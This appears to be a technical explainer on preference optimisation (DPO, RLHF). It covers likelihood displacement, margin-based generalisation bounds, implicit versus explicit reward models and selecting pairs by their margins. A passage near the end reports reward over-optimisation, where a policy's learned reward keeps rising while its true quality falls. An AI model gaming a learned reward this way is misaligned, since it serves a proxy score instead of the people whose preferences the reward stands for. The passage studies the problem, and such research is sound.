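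This loss equals the DPO loss while the preferred response's probability is at or above its reference value. Below that value, the probability keeps falling only if $g_w\cdot g_l > (1+\lambda/\beta)\|g_w\|^2$. This threshold does not depend on the margin, whereas the threshold with the likelihood term does.

In the opening example, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 2.30. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 1.15, which lowers the margin from 0.46 to −0.69 and raises the displaced policy's loss to 1.10, above the reference policy's loss of 0.693.

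DPO-Positive's penalty does not rule out displacement. If the preferred response's probability stays at 0.01 while the dispreferred response's goes to zero, the margin still goes to infinity and the loss to zero. With unanimous labels, DPO-Positive therefore still has no finite optimum, and a large enough margin can offset the penalty for any fixed fall in the preferred response's probability. The penalty also moves the optimum away from RLHF's wherever RLHF's optimal policy would lower the probability of a preferred response.

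### Filtering similar pairs

Filtering changes the training data instead of the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs increased refusal rates more than DPO with a likelihood term on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more caused refusal rates to fall again.

The results on margin maximisation still apply to the pairs that remain after filtering, but filtering can change the hard-margin direction, because pairs of similar responses often have small feature differences and are therefore likely to be support pairs. Filtering also reduces coverage, and discarding at least 85% of a dataset may be too much when the aim is broader than refusing requests.

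Ren and Sutherland fine-tune the model on both responses in each pair before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is less unlikely when DPO begins. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's responses better than those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. This method changes the reference policy but not the DPO loss function, so the loss still depends on the margin in the same way.

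### When a fall is expected

The preferred response can become less likely even when training succeeds. That response was only the better of two, and the policy may have shifted probability to responses better than both. The RLHF optimum multiplies the preferred response's reference probability by $e^{r^*(x,y_w)/\beta}/Z(x)$, so the response becomes less likely whenever its reward is below $\beta\log Z(x)$.

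The opening example could be such a case. Its final policy is exactly the RLHF optimum if the preferred response has a reward 0.46 higher than the dispreferred one, and every response outside the pair has a reward 0.25 higher than the preferred one. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 0.25 means that 56% of annotators would choose an outside response over the preferred one. But the pair alone contains no information about outside responses, and the same fall would be a mistake if those responses were worse.

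Rafailov and three co-authors made a broader argument in 2024, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarises as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. The argument rests on the average log-ratio. If the preferred responses are samples from the reference policy, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

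Any change to the policy then lowers the average log-probability of preferred responses. Fine-tuning on those responses before DPO makes the assumption more plausible, but "inevitably" is too strong. Annotators select preferred responses for quality, so these responses need not be typical samples from the reference policy. The low-CHES pairs also show that the probabilities of preferred responses can rise.

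Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. Displacement in the refusal experiment cannot be benign either, because if every refusal has a higher reward than every compliant answer, the RLHF optimum must increase the total probability of refusing for any $\beta$.

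## What a large margin says about reward models and trained policies

A large margin on the training pairs is useful only if new pairs get positive margins too. Classical learning theory gives a reason to expect this, but only for margins measured relative to the length of the parameter vector.

### Margins and generalisation bounds

Let each pair have a margin of $w \cdot z$, as in log-linear DPO, where $w$ is the parameter change and every vector $z$ has length at most $R$. Suppose the $n$ training pairs are independent draws from the same source as future pairs, and choose a length limit $B$ and a threshold $\rho$ in advance. A standard bound then holds with 95% probability for every $w$ no longer than $B$:

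$$\Pr(\text{new margin} \le 0) \;\le\; \text{share of training pairs with margin below } \rho \;+\; \frac{2BR}{\rho\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{1.5}{n}}.$$

If the worst-case margin is at least $\rho$, the first term is zero, and the bound depends on the normalised margin $\rho/B$. With 60,000 pairs, $R = 1$ and a normalised margin of 0.1, at most 8.7% of new pairs get the wrong sign. Reducing the normalised margin to 0.01 raises the bound to 82%, which is too loose to be useful.

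A raw margin gives no such guarantee. Multiplying $\beta$ by 10 multiplies every margin by 10, but it also multiplies $R$ by 10, so the bound stays the same. Longer training also increases the raw margin much more than it tightens the bound. In the two-pair example from the discussion of gradient descent, the worst-case margin grows from 0.44 to 13.8 between $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = 1{,}000{,}000$, a factor of 31. Divided by the parameter length, it grows only from 0.56 to 0.88, which reduces the middle term of the bound by 36%.

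A large margin is possible even when the labels are random. Suppose the $n$ vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and coin flips decide which response counts as preferred. Setting $w$ to the sum of the vectors gives every pair a margin of 1, and setting it to 10 times that sum gives every pair a margin of 10. Neither choice can predict new coin flips. The normalised margin is $1/\sqrt{n}$ in both cases, which makes the middle term of the bound 2, so the bound correctly rules nothing out.

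For neural networks, whose margins are not linear in the parameters, similar bounds use other measures of size and are usually too loose to be informative. They also cover only the ranking of new pairs from the same source, not the text that the policy generates.

### When training margins carry over to new pairs

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) analyses DPO after a limited number of steps, when margins are still small. Im and Li hold the model's final hidden vector $g(x)$ fixed for each prompt and train only the matrix that turns it into token scores. Each response is a single token, so the normaliser cancels and the margin is exactly linear in the trained parameters.

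The prompts belong to $K$ concepts, such as personality traits. Each concept has two clusters, one expressing the trait and one expressing its opposite. The hidden vectors in these clusters follow Gaussian distributions around $b + c_i$ and $b - c_i$. All prompts share the vector $b$, and the concept vectors $c_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $b$ and to one another. Every prompt in a cluster has the same preferred and rejected tokens, the opposite cluster reverses them, and no labels are wrong.

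Under gradient flow, the margin $\tilde m$ of a new pair changes at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\; s_i\; g(\tilde x)\cdot g(x_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs. The factor $s_i$ is 2 if training pair $i$ has the same preferred and rejected tokens as the new pair, −2 if it has them reversed and 0 if the two pairs share no tokens.

Suppose the squared length of $b$ is 0.1, and ignore the spread within clusters. A training pair from the new prompt's own cluster then contributes 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, before weighting. A pair from the opposite cluster contributes −2 × (0.1 − 1) = 1.8, so it also raises the margin. A pair from another concept that shares one token contributes 0.1 or −0.1. The new margin therefore rises as long as few concepts share tokens.

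Im and Li prove that with $Q$ prompts in each cluster, every training margin lies between 0.027 and 1.10 at a time proportional to $K/\beta^2$. With high probability, the error on new pairs at that time satisfies

$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

The theorem requires narrow clusters, limited sharing of tokens between concepts and hidden vectors with at most $5Q$ dimensions, where $Q$ is the number of prompts per cluster. The paper also claims that a larger $Q$ shortens the necessary training, but $Q$ cancels from its formula for the training time.

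The bound grows in proportion to the number of concepts, which is mild compared with the exponential in $Q$. But it falls below 100% only at about 5.6 billion prompts per cluster with one concept, and about 7.4 billion with 16. A tighter bound in an appendix improves as the clusters become narrower.

The guarantee applies while all the gradient weights are still between 0.25 and 0.5, long before training approaches the hard-margin direction. It holds even if some training margins are only 0.027. New pairs get margins with the right sign because their hidden vectors resemble those of the training prompts, and larger margins would not strengthen this argument. Doubling $\beta$ and training for the same time would make these early margins about four times as large without changing which new pairs the policy ranks correctly.

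Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-7B on statements that express or contradict a persona, such as being risk-averse. They used 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. Margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly with more personas, as the theory predicts. A simple cause is that each of $K$ personas supplies only a $1/K$ share of the average gradient. The personas also differed between runs, so their difficulty may have varied.

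These runs do not meet the theorem's conditions. Each cluster had 450 training statements, but the theorem requires at least 820 for the model's 4,096-dimensional hidden vectors. The theorem also assumes that no two concepts have the same pair of responses, but every persona used Yes and No. Im and Li derive how rewards change for responses of several tokens, but they prove no guarantee for that case.

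### Wrong labels shrink margins before they change rankings

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, extend the analysis to wrong labels. They consider a single concept whose two clusters lie on a sphere, and reverse each training label with probability $\varepsilon$. If training stops early enough, the error on new pairs with correct labels satisfies, with high probability,

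$$\text{error} \le C\exp\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the dimension of the hidden vectors and $\gamma$ here measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. The noise rate does not appear in the bound. It appears only in a condition that $\varepsilon$ must be below 50% by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The clusters must also be far enough apart.

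This follows from the gradient. Early in training, all pairs have nearly the same weight, and a wrong label reverses a pair's contribution. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the expected update is therefore $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the update without noise, in the same direction. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, margins grow half as fast, but with enough data the policy ranks almost the same new pairs correctly. This noise rate is realistic. Im and Li cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset are wrong.

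The argument holds for any loss that slopes downwards at a margin of zero, including DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. It does not extend to very long training, because as margins grow, the loss gives relatively more weight to pairs that the policy still gets wrong, many of which may be mislabelled.

### Why language models make poor implicit reward models

DPO's implicit reward can serve as a reward model for ranking responses. An explicit reward model instead replaces the language model's output layer with a single vector $u$ and scores a response by $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden vector after the whole response. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same logistic loss. Even so, Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that implicit reward models rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, especially when the responses differ from the training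 data.

A policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still almost never generate a correct response. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects the explanation that DPO generalises poorly because writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* gives a version of that explanation, arguing that DPO learns to generate rather than to discriminate. A counterexample is a policy that multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. Its implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one, but its probability of answering correctly is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times that of the reference policy. With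 $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, so if the reference policy answers correctly with a probability of $10^{-30}$, the new policy does so with a probability of at most about $2.2 \times 10^{-26}$.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, but as a policy it never generated a valid route.

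Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to wording. If hidden vectors are fixed and each response is one token, a DPO step changes only the output vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, because the normaliser cancels. The difference in implicit reward between two tokens absent from the training data therefore stays at zero however long training lasts, so the implicit reward model's accuracy on such pairs is 50%, counting ties as half correct.

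An explicit model can do better because all responses share the vector $u$. On separable data, the direction of $u$ converges to the hard-margin direction for the differences between hidden vectors, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. The model therefore eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the hard-margin direction does. Both models' training margins grow without bound and both losses go to zero, so one cannot tell from the training curves which model will generalise.

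With longer responses, implicit rewards can even move in the wrong direction for paraphrases. How training on a preferred token $v$ affects the reward of another token $\bar y$ depends on the coefficient

$$\mathbb{1}[\bar y = v] - \pi(\bar y \mid c_v) - \pi(v \mid c_{\bar y}) + \sum_z \pi(z \mid c_{\bar y})\,\pi(z \mid c_v),$$

where $c_v$ and $c_{\bar y}$ are the texts before each token. Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. If the two contexts have similar hidden vectors, training on "Yes" raises its own reward with a coefficient of 0.5 and changes the reward of "Sure" with a coefficient of −0.5. The two words compete for probability even though they mean the same thing.

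To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. They then tested the models on paraphrases of those wordings. The table shows average accuracy on new prompts, with the Hamiltonian cycle results for comparison.

| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 98.0% | 99.3% |
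| Agreement, original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement, paraphrased | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 1.9% is far worse than chance. Raising the margin between the original responses lowered it between their paraphrases.

This test is extreme because the training data had only eight distinct responses. In a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained six models with up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on ordinary test pairs and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject rather than wording.

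### Sparse rewards and sample size

Shi and colleagues give a statistical reason for the gap. In their constructed task, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. An explicit reward model can exploit this sparsity. A DPO policy has to give the first token $a$ a probability that also reflects what may follow it, so its target for that token is

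$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid a)}\left[e^{r^*(a,b)/\beta}\right].$$

This quantity combines the reward with the reference policy's predictions, and it can depend on all $d$ features even when the reward depends on only a few.

With $n$ pairs and $d$ features, the reward model's mean squared error in reward differences can be of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's remains of order $d/n$. Both models can represent the correct solution here, so misspecification does not explain DPO's disadvantage. By contrast, Shi and colleagues summarise earlier error rates from Nika and colleagues as $d/n$ for DPO and $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF, which favours DPO once there are more pairs than features.

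The reward model's advantage may be small in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2–7.5% of a reward model's features are enough for effective fine-tuning. With 4,096 features, $k \log d$ is then 35–62% of $d$, so the reward model's error would be lower by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants.

The faster rate also requires an estimator that directly limits the number of non-zero parameters, which is computationally hard. An efficient version, which penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values, guarantees only a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Shi and colleagues prove the lower bound on DPO's error for $n$ of order $d^2$ or more, and in that range the efficient estimator's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. The theorem therefore does not show that reward models have an advantage when trained in the usual way, without a sparsity constraint.

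Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, but explicit reward models did better than DPO as the number of pairs fell. This fits the statistical theory, but it also fits the wording explanation, because smaller datasets contain fewer ways of saying the same thing.

### Choosing training pairs by their margins

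Developers also use margins to choose training pairs, and two common rules conflict. One keeps pairs with large explicit margins, where a reward model's scores indicate a clear difference in quality. The other keeps pairs with small implicit margins, where the policy does not yet separate the two responses. If a pair has large margins of both kinds, the first rule keeps it and the second discards it.

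Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two rules. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the implicit margin equals the explicit one, so the difference between them measures how much the policy has left to learn. Their metric, alignment potential, is

$$M_{AP} = |m_{\mathrm{exp}}| - |m_{\mathrm{imp}}|,$$

where $m_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the pair's explicit margin under the reward model and $m_{\mathrm{imp}}$ is its implicit margin under the current policy.

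Taking the absolute value of each margin before subtracting reduces the influence of reward model errors. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 and the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the gap is 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so this mislabelled pair would be among the first selected for training. With them, the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the metric also gives low scores to pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right.

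Before training, DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response, which would reduce the metric to the explicit margin. Huang and colleagues therefore use SimPO's reward, which has no reference policy. But the equality between implicit and explicit margins does not hold for SimPO's reward, so in practice the metric is a heuristic. The metric's two terms are also on different scales, and $\beta$ sets which one dominates.

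They also prove that training on the pairs with the largest gaps needs less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The proof assumes that the policy has a free parameter for every response, that the rewards are correct, and that the gap is defined without the separate absolute values. Selecting pairs by this gap would pick the mislabelled pair above early on, while selecting by alignment potential would skip it.

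The first experiment used SimPO to train a Llama and a Gemma model on 40% of an existing dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Selecting those pairs by alignment potential rather than at random raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 percentage points for the Llama model and 6.2 for the Gemma model. It also did better than selecting by either margin alone.

A second experiment started with pairs for 10,000 prompts and added 10,000 more. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

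| Added data | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | Gemma-2-9B, SimPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29.8 / 23.6 | 28.5 / 24.2 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.9 / 45.2 |
| More UltraFeedback prompts | 42.7 / 35.0 | 35.8 / 28.5 | 62.6 / 56.4 | 66.4 / 53.5 |
| Generated prompts, largest explicit margins | 40.0 / 31.4 | 41.1 / 32.6 | 63.3 / 56.0 | 66.8 / 61.0 |
| Generated prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.8 / 35.4 | 43.8 / 34.6 | 63.9 / 56.6 | 66.9 / 60.9 |

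Alignment potential beats the explicit margin in seven of the eight comparisons, but the differences on Gemma are less than a point. With DPO, it gains at most 1.3 points over adding more UltraFeedback prompts. The case for selecting by margin is therefore stronger for SimPO, whose reward is used to calculate the implicit margin in the metric.

### From the reward model's margins to the policy

In RLHF, a reward model has to guide further training as well as rank responses. Larger margins can speed up this training. Take a policy with a separate score for each response, which a softmax turns into probabilities $\pi_i$. The gradient of the mean reward $\bar r$ with respect to the score of response $i$ is $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$, so its squared length is

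$$\sum_i \pi_i^2 (r_i - \bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. If this variance is low, the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. The KL penalty does not change this at the start of training, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy.

Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models had consistently larger margins than implicit ones, after dividing by the standard deviation of each model's rewards. They cite another 2025 paper by Razin and others as evidence that such margins help reinforcement learning. The division matters because multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the gradient by 10, and a developer could have the same effect by raising the learning rate.

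Margins on a fixed dataset can still be misleading, because reward variance depends on what the policy generates. Suppose the policy almost always produces response A or response B, each about half the time, and the reward model scores them 0.01 apart. It may score two other responses in its test data 5 apart, but the policy rarely produces those. The reward variance is then about 0.000025, and training changes the policy very little at first.

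Larger margins can also make a policy worse, because they amplify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed response a probability of 0.1%. The reward model scores this response 1 and all others 0, but the true rewards are −1 and 0. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy produces the flawed response 0.7% of the time. If the reward model's margins were five times as large, with the same ranking and the same $\beta$, the policy would produce it 96% of the time.

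This is an example of over-optimisation, in which a policy's score on a learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it in 2023 with a separate "gold" reward model standing in for true preferences. As they optimised against the learned reward, the gold score first rose and then fell. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policies can deteriorate in a similar way, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation experiments.

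### Reading a margin curve

If the average margin on the training pairs is rising, the policy is on average moving away from the reference policy in the direction of the labels. Developers cannot infer from this alone that the policy ranks new pairs better or writes better responses.

Plotting the margin on held-out pairs is better but can still mislead. Suppose a policy ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and all its margins are either 1.1 or −1.1. The average margin is 0.55 and the loss is 0.56. If further training makes the policy more confident, so that every margin grows to 3 or −3, the average rises to 1.5, but accuracy stays at 75% and the loss rises to 0.80.

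The following measurements, taken together, are more informative.

| Measurement | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Margin divided by $\beta$ | Differences between runs that come only from the coefficient |
| Loss and share of positive margins on held-out pairs | Overconfidence and poor generalisation |
| Share of positive margins on paraphrased pairs | Reliance on particular wording |
| Log-probability of preferred responses | Likelihood displacement |
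| KL divergence from the reference policy | Large changes that may lead to over-optimisation |
| Independent ratings of generated responses | Policies that rank well but write badly |

The Hamiltonian cycle experiment illustrates why developers need the independent ratings even when every other measurement looks good. The comparison of HPS with pairwise DPO also showed that a much larger margin does not necessarily bring a higher reward score.
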